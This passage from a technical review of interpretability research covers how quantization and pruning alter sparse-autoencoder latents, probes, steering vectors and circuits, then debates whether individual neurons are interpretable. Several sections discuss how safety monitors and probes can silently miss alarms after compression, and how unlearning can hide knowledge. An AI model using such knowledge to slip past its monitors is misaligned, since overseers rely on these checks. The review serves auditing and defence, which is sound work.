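| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371% |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Rounding Gemma's weights to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of the latents but lowered perplexity on all five text samples that Duan tried. With more context, rounding to 6 bits also lowered perplexity, by 3.5%. Someone who chose a bit width by perplexity alone could pick a setting that changes half the latents.

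The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the original Gemma did surprisingly badly. Its perplexity was 459, or 46 with more context, while Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller, scored 68. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect Gemma to do better. If something in the set-up was hurting Gemma's performance, a small change to its weights could have improved it by accident. On Pythia, perplexity rose at every step as fewer features survived, so there it was a reasonable sign of feature loss.

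### Why strong latents survive

A latent's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it would survive 6-bit rounding. In Gemma, 5% of the latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. The figures for Pythia were 13% and 96%.

Duan's explanation is that rounding adds a disturbance which drowns out weak signals. If the disturbance is independent of the latent's activity, the correlation is

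1 / √(1 + n²)

where *n* is the standard deviation of the disturbance divided by that of the latent's own activations. The cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to *n* = 0.48. With the same disturbance, a latent twice as strong would have a correlation of 0.97 and one half as strong would have 0.72.

Pruning harmed mostly the same latents as rounding did. Duan pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version, which meant removing about 16% of the weights in Gemma and 17.5% in Pythia. The latents that did not survive pruning and those that did not survive rounding had a *Jaccard overlap* (the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union) of 0.79 on Gemma and 0.86 on Pythia. On Gemma, fewer latents survived pruning than rounding, so 0.79 is about as high as the overlap could be. Pruning there degraded nearly every latent that rounding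 did, and some others.

### What the survival rate leaves out

The share of latents that survive depends heavily on the cut-off. On Pythia at 6 bits, 62.4% survived at a cut-off of 0.9, but 80.1% would survive at 0.8 and 44.4% at 0.95. Only 1% were damaged, so most of the latents that didn't survive were blurred and still responded to many of the same tokens.

The test is too lenient about changes in scale, because correlation ignores them. If rounding halved every activation of a latent, the correlation would still be 1. But a monitor that raises an alarm when the latent exceeds 6 would miss an input on which rounding had reduced the latent's activation from 10 to 5.

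The main results also come from one layer in each model. Duan repeated the test on layer 2 of Pythia and reports that the pattern holds there too. But when the model was rounded to 6 bits, 99.95% of the latents in layer 2 survived, compared with 62.4% in layer 4, so one layer's survival rate doesn't describe the whole model. Errors probably build up as each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and differences between the two SAEs could also contribute.

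Duan tested only round-to-nearest quantization, and more careful methods may preserve more latents at the same bit width. The study also didn't test whether degraded latents affect the model's output as they did before. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. It suggests that a blurred feature is still usable alone, but a precise meaning depends on many features at once and so is lost sooner. Nobody has checked this explanation by examining the models' internals.

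### Pruning and rare latents

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained one SAE on the original model and another on the pruned one, then compared the two SAEs' decoder directions. They counted a latent as surviving if it and a latent in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model and share of weights removed | Original perplexity | Magnitude: survived | Magnitude: perplexity | Wanda: survived | Wanda: perplexity |
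|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 410 | 21% | 2,359 | 79% | 489 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 64 | 52% | 333 | 67% | 822 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 17.7 | 51% | 2,583 | 71% | 53 |

More latents survived Wanda than magnitude pruning in every case, including on Gemma 3, where Wanda raised perplexity more. The magnitude-pruned Llama model could barely predict text, yet half its latents had a match.

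Borobia and colleagues' most surprising result was that rarely active latents survived much better than frequently active ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent latents carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb these latents.

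The choice of seeds may explain part of this. SAEs with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents even on the same model, so Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for their comparisons. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models also started from the same directions, rarely active latents might match because training had moved them so little. This would help explain why 77% of the rarest latents matched in the nearly useless Llama model, but only 1.5% of the most frequent. Duan's test doesn't have this problem because it uses one fixed SAE, and frequent latents were more likely to degrade there too. The direction of the effect is therefore probably right, but its size is doubtful.

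Borobia and colleagues also ablated the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched latents, one at a time. The effects on the model's predictions in Gemma 3 were almost identical, with an average KL divergence of 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst-matched. They conclude that geometric survival doesn't predict causal importance.

However, their procedure apparently replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the result with the model's normal output. If so, each figure includes the effect of the reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. If that error accounts for 0.69, it would hide most differences between individual latents. The experiment needs a baseline in which the SAE reconstructs the activation with nothing ablated. Until someone runs that baseline, we can't say whether the surviving latents are more important.

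### Reusing the original SAE

Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B's attention and MLP layers, then compared several SAEs on the pruned model. The table gives the results for the residual stream at layer 12. The right column shows how much the pruned model's predictions changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Change in predictions (KL) |
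|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 86.7% | 0.114 |
| The same SAE with 25% of its own weights removed | 86.7% | 0.112 |
| The same SAE with 50% of its own weights removed | 82.8% | 0.189 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 88.3% | 0.219 |

The original SAE explained slightly less variance than the retrained one but preserved the pruned model's predictions better. The gap in variance explained was larger for MLP outputs (63% against 75%). In tests that edit one fact while preserving others, the retrained SAE did better at changing a city's country (0.64 against 0.58), and the original did better at changing a Nobel laureate's country of birth (0.79 against 0.63). Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining an SAE for every compressed version may be unnecessary.

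These scores measure whether the latents as a group can describe the pruned model's activations. Duan's test measures whether each latent still responds to the same tokens. In an extreme case, an SAE could pass one test perfectly and fail the other completely:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, original model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent B, original model | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
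| Latent A, compressed model | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Latent B, compressed model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The same two directions make up the activations in both models, so the SAE reconstructs both perfectly. But the latents have swapped meanings, and the correlation for each is −1.

Real changes are much milder, and the strength of the latents is probably more important. Suppose half the active latents have a strength of 10 and survive, while the other half have a strength of 1 and degrade. The weak ones contribute about 1% of the squared strength, so the reconstruction would hardly worsen. Confirming this would require calculating Duan's correlations on the model that Gupte and colleagues pruned.

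An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even after pruning has ruined the model's predictions. Borobia and colleagues applied a public SAE to Gemma 3 1B after Wanda had removed half of the model's weights. The share of variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. They recommend reusing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda, but the low reconstruction error doesn't show that this model still computes anything useful with the latents.

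*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) reports a "catastrophic interpretability collapse", but it isn't evidence about compressed language models. Roy and colleagues trained SAEs inside small image networks and reduced the number of latents that could be active from 500 to 50, rather than pruning or quantizing a trained model for deployment. Afterwards, 34% of latents on one dataset and 63% on another almost never fired. Two of the paper's tables also conflict. For the simpler dataset, one gives 1,188 specialised latents at the end of this process, while the other gives 1,188 at the start and 328 at the end.

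### Compressing the activations that train an SAE

Researchers can also compress the activations used to train an SAE, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. They often store these activations on disk before training, and the caches are so large that compressing them is tempting. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested how this compression affects the SAE's latents.

Yeung trained SAEs on compressed and uncompressed caches from layer 6 of GPT-2, using the same seed and token order. A latent counts as recovered if its activations correlate above 0.9 with those of any latent in the new SAE. The column for stable latents includes only those that also appeared with two other seeds.

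| Training data | Variance unexplained | Latents recovered | Stable latents recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit cache | 13.55% | 59% | 96% |
| 8-bit cache, channels standardised | 13.56% | 53% | 94% |
| 4-bit cache, channels standardised | 13.59% | 38% | 89% |
| 4-bit cache, one scale per token | 19.68% | 16% | 59% |
| Uncompressed cache, new seed | 13.55% | 23% | 100% by definition |

An exact copy of the cache gave an identical SAE. But when Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest possible amount, the new SAE recovered only about 70% of the latents. Small differences can grow if they occur early in training. A change of one part in ten million to the first batch reduced recovery to 65%, while the same change halfway through training left it at 99.9%. The 59% recovery rate with 16-bit storage therefore doesn't mean that the format destroyed 41% of the information. Yeung treats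 a format as usable if its recovery rate exceeds the 23% that a new seed gives.

The simple 4-bit format fails this test because a few entries of GPT-2's activation vectors, its *outlier channels*, are much larger than the rest. If the largest entry for a token is 70, the spacing is 10 and every entry below 5 becomes zero. Subtracting each channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding solves most of the problem. (The standardised caches in the table also rotate the activations, which made no detectable difference at 4 bits.)

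Most of the latents lost in the usable formats would also have been lost with a new seed. These formats kept 89–96% of the stable latents but only 27–54% of the others. With standardised 4-bit storage, fewer than 1% of the stable latents were missing in all three seeds, compared with 24% for the simple 4-bit format. Weakly active latents were again the most likely to be lost, although here average activation predicted recovery better than peak activation did.

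Yeung then asked whether the missing latents had disappeared or whether the new SAE had divided the same activity differently. If a latent had split into a few pieces, the four most closely correlated latents in the new SAE should be enough to rebuild it. This worked for only 12–15% of the missing latents in the usable formats, and a new seed gave a similar figure. But most of the others had not disappeared completely. After the change to one value in a million, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 raised recovery from 70.5% to 89.8%. The main directions of the missing latents also accounted for the new SAE's unmatched latents about 90% as well as they accounted for the missing ones, compared with about 30% for random directions. The new SAE therefore seems to cover much the same region of activation space but to divide it differently, rarely by simply splitting the old latents.

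Yeung found that variance unexplained barely changed across the usable formats, although the share of latents recovered fell from 59% to 38%. This also supports the explanation of how Duan and Gupte and colleagues can both be right.

However, retraining is the wrong way to test whether an existing SAE still works after compression. When Yeung applied the original SAE to the compressed activations, as Duan did with rounded models, almost every latent passed the 0.9 threshold in all the usable formats. Yeung could predict which latents would change most from the size of the compression error and the margin by which each latent usually made it into the *k* active ones. Duan's survival rates may also depend on the SAE's cut-offs as well as on the model.

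### Steering vectors, probes and circuits

Quantization seems to preserve directions obtained by averaging over many examples better than it preserves individual latents. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors separately from the original and quantized versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 with NF4. But a vector can stay similar even when the quantized model performs worse. Without steering, NF4 reduced the accuracy of one model, Mistral, on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5%.

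*One Vector or Many?* (2026) compared steering interventions fitted on the original model with ones refitted after quantization. At 8 bits, the two differed no more than two fits on the original model did. With NF4, the difference was two to four times larger. At the strongest setting, both versions still removed 88–92% of the toxicity in the model's output, so refitting helped little in practice there.

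Monitoring probes show a similar pattern. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), quantization alone did little harm to most probes trained on the original model, though NF4 affected some on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model more visibly. Later fine-tuning of the model's refusals did much more damage. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) examined the smaller numerical differences caused by changing calculation precision or batch size. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed, but overall accuracy understated the changes by a factor of two to nine because verdicts that became right offset others that became wrong.

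Compression can also change what a component does without removing it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested it on indirect object identification, the name task from the patching experiments. They removed 30% of the MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and left all 26 attention heads in the known circuit intact. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, below the 50% that guessing between the two names would give. The heads that normally copy the right name copied the wrong one instead. In one of them, 65% of the attention went to the wrong name and 5% to the right one.

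This model had a lower (better) perplexity than one that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random (75 against 140), but it did worse on the task, where the other model had 36% accuracy. Testing accuracy on the task would have revealed the problem but not its location. The cause is also uncertain, because the paper's method removes the neurons with the smallest weights, while its explanation is that those with the largest weights were lost. Perplexity was 11.5 before pruning, so few people would deploy either pruned model.

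### What an auditor should measure again

An auditor should test the exact compressed version that will be deployed, because results for one quantization method, bit width or layer may not hold for another. The measurements that need repeating depend on how the original evidence will be used.

| Evidence from the original model | What to measure on the compressed model |
|---|---|
| A latent or probe that triggers an alarm | Detections and false alarms on labelled examples at the actual threshold, and how many individual verdicts changed |
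| A steering vector | Its effect and side effects at the strengths in use, and the model's ability without steering |
| A circuit | Which components affect the answer, and whether each still pushes it in the same direction |
| A description of the model's features | The correlation and change in strength of each important latent, in every layer the description covers |

The labelled examples should include rare cases. A latent for a dangerous request may be active on so few ordinary tokens that Duan's test would exclude it, so a good average survival rate would not show whether that latent survived. If the latent's activations have only become smaller, lowering the threshold may be enough, but if it now responds to different inputs, the auditor needs a new detector.

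An SAE trained on the original model is a sensible starting point, since it gives each latent the same definition in both models. But it can miss features that appear only after compression. To look for those, an auditor can train SAEs on the compressed model with several seeds, train equally many on the original, and check whether the SAEs differ more between the two models than between seeds on the same model.

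## The car detector among dog neurons

Researchers built SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders because they believed individual neurons were too mixed up to study directly. They based that belief partly on a circuit in an image classifier that seemed to store a feature for cars across neurons for dogs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, concluded that they had misread it. Studies published the next month support his view that people can interpret far more neurons than researchers used to think. The studies are weaker evidence about how features share the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

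### A car feature without a car neuron

InceptionV1 is a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how some of its neurons build on earlier ones. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected another car neuron there.

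They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place in a picture, so a later layer could still tell them apart. In a made-up example with four dog neurons, each breed activates one neuron at strength 1, and a car activates all four at strength 0.5. A later neuron adds up the four activations and subtracts 1.5. The result is 0.5 for a car and −0.5 for a dog, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network has recovered "car" without a dedicated car neuron in the earlier layer. Two dogs of different breeds also produce 0.5, so saving a neuron this way causes occasional false detections of a car.

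The circuit was persuasive because the network already had a clean car neuron and then seemed to mix it with something else. The mixing therefore looked like something training favoured rather than a failure to separate two similar things.

The article's other well-known example was neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that these share no subtle feature. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because one weight between two neurons that each respond to five features could stand for any of 25 connections.

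### "Nothing reads that combination"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects both examples. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and calls the piece an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata's main objection to the car circuit is that "nothing reads that combination". If the network had stored "car" across the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, as the neuron that subtracts 1.5 does in the example above. Cammarata reports that no such neuron exists and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

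According to Gao Yunyi's Chinese summary of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the "dog" neurons seem instead to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description as well as a dog does, and the signal then goes to both the car and the dog classification circuits. Cammarata's team reached this interpretation by tracing gradients and ablating connections.

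The old label came partly from *feature visualization*, which adjusts an arbitrary starting image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Dogs are far more common than cars in the training images, and many neurons respond to dogs, so the adjustments tended to settle on a dog whatever the neuron's more general role. The newer method keeps the search close to the activations that real photographs produce. It also looks for the images that push a neuron's activation furthest in the negative direction.

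Examined with these tools, 4e:55 appears to detect V shapes. Gao Yunyi lists pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat among the images that activate it, and round faces, balls and wheels among those that suppress it. The flames and water jets are the best evidence for V shapes, since they have nothing to do with cats or cars.

Descriptions this broad are easy to fit after the fact, so it matters whether they predict anything new. The 2020 article set a good standard in its tests of curve detectors. The researchers drew artificial curves, rotated them to see when each neuron stopped firing, and checked that later neurons used the signal to detect circles and spirals. The equivalent test for 4e:55 would be to draw plain V shapes and vary the angle. The "dog" neurons should respond to a head-on bus and ignore a dog in profile. On their own, they should also be of little use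 for telling a head-on car from a head-on dog. If a classifier could easily tell the two apart using only those neurons, they would contain more information than Cammarata's label implies.

The claim that nothing later in the network uses the combination is also a negative result. A later layer could recover "car" through many weak connections, which are harder to find than one strong one. Still, the original interpretation needed evidence that something uses the combination, and without it the circuit can't support the conclusions that the field drew from it.

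### Smaller networks with coarser neurons

Cammarata's more general argument comes from training new versions of the network. The original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Architectural changes that help deep layers learn raised the share of readable neurons there to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata blames the old result on layers that trained badly, and says weak visualization tools made it worse.

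The retrained networks covered a 300-fold range in size, and Cammarata found them broadly readable at every size. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read. Instead, one neuron in a small network responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is better evidence than reinterpreting individual neurons, because it tests a prediction. But it depends on human judgements of what counts as one concept, and the classifier may not need to pack many features into its neurons. A network that only has to choose among 1,000 labels can merge types of car with little loss of accuracy, whereas a language model has to predict particular words, so merging "Lennon" with "McCartney" would cause errors.

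### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains this as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one narrow role during training, then extends to related cases, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and found that its least readable neurons were extending to related cases too.

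A chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts, so few pairs, if any, would count against this explanation. Gao Yunyi illustrates the idea with a neuron that goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, a dog in a field of flowers and finally broccoli. Training records can show whether a neuron acquired its roles in the proposed order. Such records support the explanation in the "iy" case, which makes it more convincing than one based only on the finished network.

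Recursive generalization is also at least partly compatible with superposition. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, related words shared directions most visibly when the network was short of dimensions. A neuron that represents a family of related concepts could therefore save space as well as generalize. Cammarata's evidence counts against arbitrary packing, in which the network assigns concepts to the same neuron only because they rarely occur together.

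### Ninety per cent of poles

Neurons in most current language models can have negative as well as positive activations. Each one takes two readings of the residual stream, known as the gate and the up reading, and computes

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. With a gate of 3 and an up reading of 2, the activation is about 5.7, and with an up reading of −2 it is about −5.7. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's *poles* and labels them separately because they can have different roles.

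From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles are not yet understood.

Earlier estimates were far lower. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its loosest measure. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. These studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the rise to 90% doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

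The 90% also depends on whether one includes a neuron's weaker activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated until someone noticed that the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it only read the preceding text. Cammarata included the percentage mainly because early readers wanted a number, and warns against treating it as precise.

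### Separating the claims

The essay's title covers several independent claims. Neurons could be readable when the residual stream does not have a separate dimension for each feature. Even if every neuron is readable, people might still want a learned dictionary for parts of the model that have no neurons.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, for example when two features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and a monosemantic neuron is evidence only about its own layer.

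### Circuits made of neurons

Before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce had found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where a language model should prefer "have" to "has", and ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice. To test a circuit, they kept its units and set the others to their average activations. A good circuit should preserve the model's preference, and removing only the circuit should destroy that preference.

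Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by treating each entry of the MLP's output vector as a neuron, although the nonlinearity acts on the activations before the output matrix mixes them. When Arora, Wu and colleagues used those activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but a better way of estimating each unit's effect closed that gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

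They also found small groups of neurons for the steps of a longer task, in which the model must name the capital of the state a given city is in. One group maps the city to its state, and steering these neurons changes the answer. The agreement test uses simple templates, and each circuit explains a single choice between two verb forms, so the test doesn't show how many neurons a model needs for everything else it does with a token.

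### How many neurons does a token need?

Goodfire's follow-up to the essay gives a partial answer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

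inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned this test around. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold.

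| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more selective, but the rising number means that a complete account of one token gets longer, even if each neuron in it has a clear description. These counts probably overstate the length, because they rank neurons by activation size. In Anthropic's one-layer model, pruning weights by size did much worse than pruning them by effect, and the same may be true of neurons.

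Goodfire's 7.8% figure also excludes the Qwen model's one *shared expert*, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The router may also account for some of the selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens by ordinary clustering made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests much of the effect came from sorting the tokens into groups. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

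### Descriptions and modes

A neuron can be selective without being interpretable, so Tigges and colleagues also tested what the neurons do. They traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

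AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and passages on closely related topics would make a harder test. If the error rate is 5% for both kinds of passage and a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, a model using the description to search 100,000 passages would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out about 5,000.

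Two other results come from more demanding tests. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these simulated activations for an ablated neuron's repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron is highly active. In the other, descriptions helped produce new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions alone would be weak evidence, because latents from random transformers can also score well, but substituting the simulated activations also tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

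### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied neurons' outputs. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector. If it served two unrelated purposes, that vector would have to combine the outputs for both, so the neuron would add both whenever it fired for either. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this measure, the neuron that promotes "John" has a single purpose, although it fires in unrelated contexts.

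They read the output vectors with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which estimates what an intermediate direction contributes to the final output by averaging the model's sensitivity to small changes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions add noise to the average. A lens that misses a faint second concept would make neurons look cleaner than they are, so the 1% figure needs checking with an improved lens.

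The study also answers two older objections to neurons. One is that each layer might use its own code, so that a vector written in layer 10 would mean something else in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

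By contrast, Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had assumed three months earlier that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Weight superposition also remains despite the new findings about neurons, because neurons still pass information to each other through the residual stream.

### Noise in the neurons and in the stream

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides are partly right. In a well-trained model with little spare capacity, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons.

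Her first reason is that packing features everywhere would cause too much noise. As a rough calculation, suppose an MLP with *m* neurons computes *F* features and spreads each one over *s* neurons. Each neuron then helps compute n = Fs/m features, so its single output vector has to contain all of their directions, each scaled by 1/*s*.

When one feature is present, its *s* neurons fire and together write 1 along the right direction. Each neuron also writes 1/*s* along the directions of the other n − 1 features it serves. If those directions are random, the squared length of the unwanted part is

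s(n − 1) / s² = (n − 1)/s ≈ F/m

The amount of noise therefore depends on how many features there are per neuron, and spreading each feature over more neurons doesn't reduce it.

A layer the size of those in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If it computes 100,000 features over 10 neurons each, every neuron serves about 70 features, and the unwanted part has 6.9 times the squared length of the signal. With 100 features active, the typical noise in a later reading is √(100 × 7.9 / 4096) ≈ 0.44, compared with 0.16 from overlap in the residual stream alone. At a threshold of 0.5, about 13,000 absent features would be read as present, compared with 70 from that overlap alone.

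This is one simple arrangement, and training could find a better one. The result also depends on how many features a layer computes at once. With 10 active, the noise is only 0.14, though every layer would add its own noise. A model could reduce the noise with extra thresholds or other error correction, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3 8B, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write to the same 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension. The attention heads and token embeddings also use that space. Each MLP layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and it only has to hold what that layer computes.

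A well-known example of a network computing more functions than it has neurons is also now in doubt. In a toy model, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with a lower error than they could have achieved by computing 50 and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to an accident in the set-up, a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs together and in effect changed the target the network had to match. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. This network was therefore probably not computing in superposition, though the result doesn't rule out that other networks can.

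### Splitting the weights

Linsefors's remaining reason comes from *parameter decomposition*, which splits the model's weights into pieces and uses these as its units, rather than neurons or directions in activation space. Each piece should carry out one part of the computation. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any given input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), in 2025. It uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter for an input, then trains the pieces so that those few reproduce the model's output without the others. Each piece is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

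W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where piece *c* reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. For every input *x*, a small additional network assigns each piece an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r

with *r* drawn at random between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 leaves the piece intact. At 0, the piece may be anywhere from fully present to absent, and the output has to stay the same regardless. A piece for French grammar could get an importance of 0 on English text, for example, because removing any amount of it there would change nothing. Training also pushes the importances down, so that a piece keeps a high value only where the model needs it.

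If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both with ordinary ablation might leave the output unchanged and make both look irrelevant. Removing random amounts of each would break the cancellation and expose them.

Goodfire has used VPD, a later method in the same family, to decompose the weights of a language model. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer live pieces than neurons in the MLPs. If the MLPs performed many more computations than they have neurons, one would expect a good decomposition to find more pieces than neurons.

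The count could be too low, because a decomposition that favours few active pieces might merge several rare computations into one or miss them, as an SAE can. The count also doesn't show that the pieces line up with neurons. Fifty computations could each be spread over all of a layer's 100 neurons, at right angles to one another, so that no single neuron was readable even without any superposition. Linsefors's argument therefore supports the view that MLPs don't need superposition, but Cammarata's claim about readable neurons also needs the evidence from descriptions and circuits.

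Linsefors addresses the obvious objection that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest how models might do this without packing. If a fact depends on a combination of neurons for related concepts, the number of possible facts can far exceed the number of neurons, since a thousand neurons form almost 500,000 pairs.

### Do researchers still need dictionaries?

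Analysing neurons directly avoids several artefacts of dictionaries, since it involves no reconstruction error, no sparsity penalty that could cause absorption, and no second training run that might produce different units. Neurons also make it easier to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because neuron 2,760 in one version has a natural counterpart in the other, while a crosscoder has to learn that correspondence and can get it wrong.

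Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what makes them fire and what they write, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, neurons helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

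Neurons are thus a strong baseline that any new dictionary should have to beat. But they don't cover the whole model, because attention heads also write to the residual stream, and their output isn't divided into anything like neurons. A concept that depends on a specific combination of 50 neurons may also be easier to study as a single direction, even if each neuron has a good label. Dictionaries could be useful in both cases, but as summaries to check against the neurons, not as the only way to study the model.

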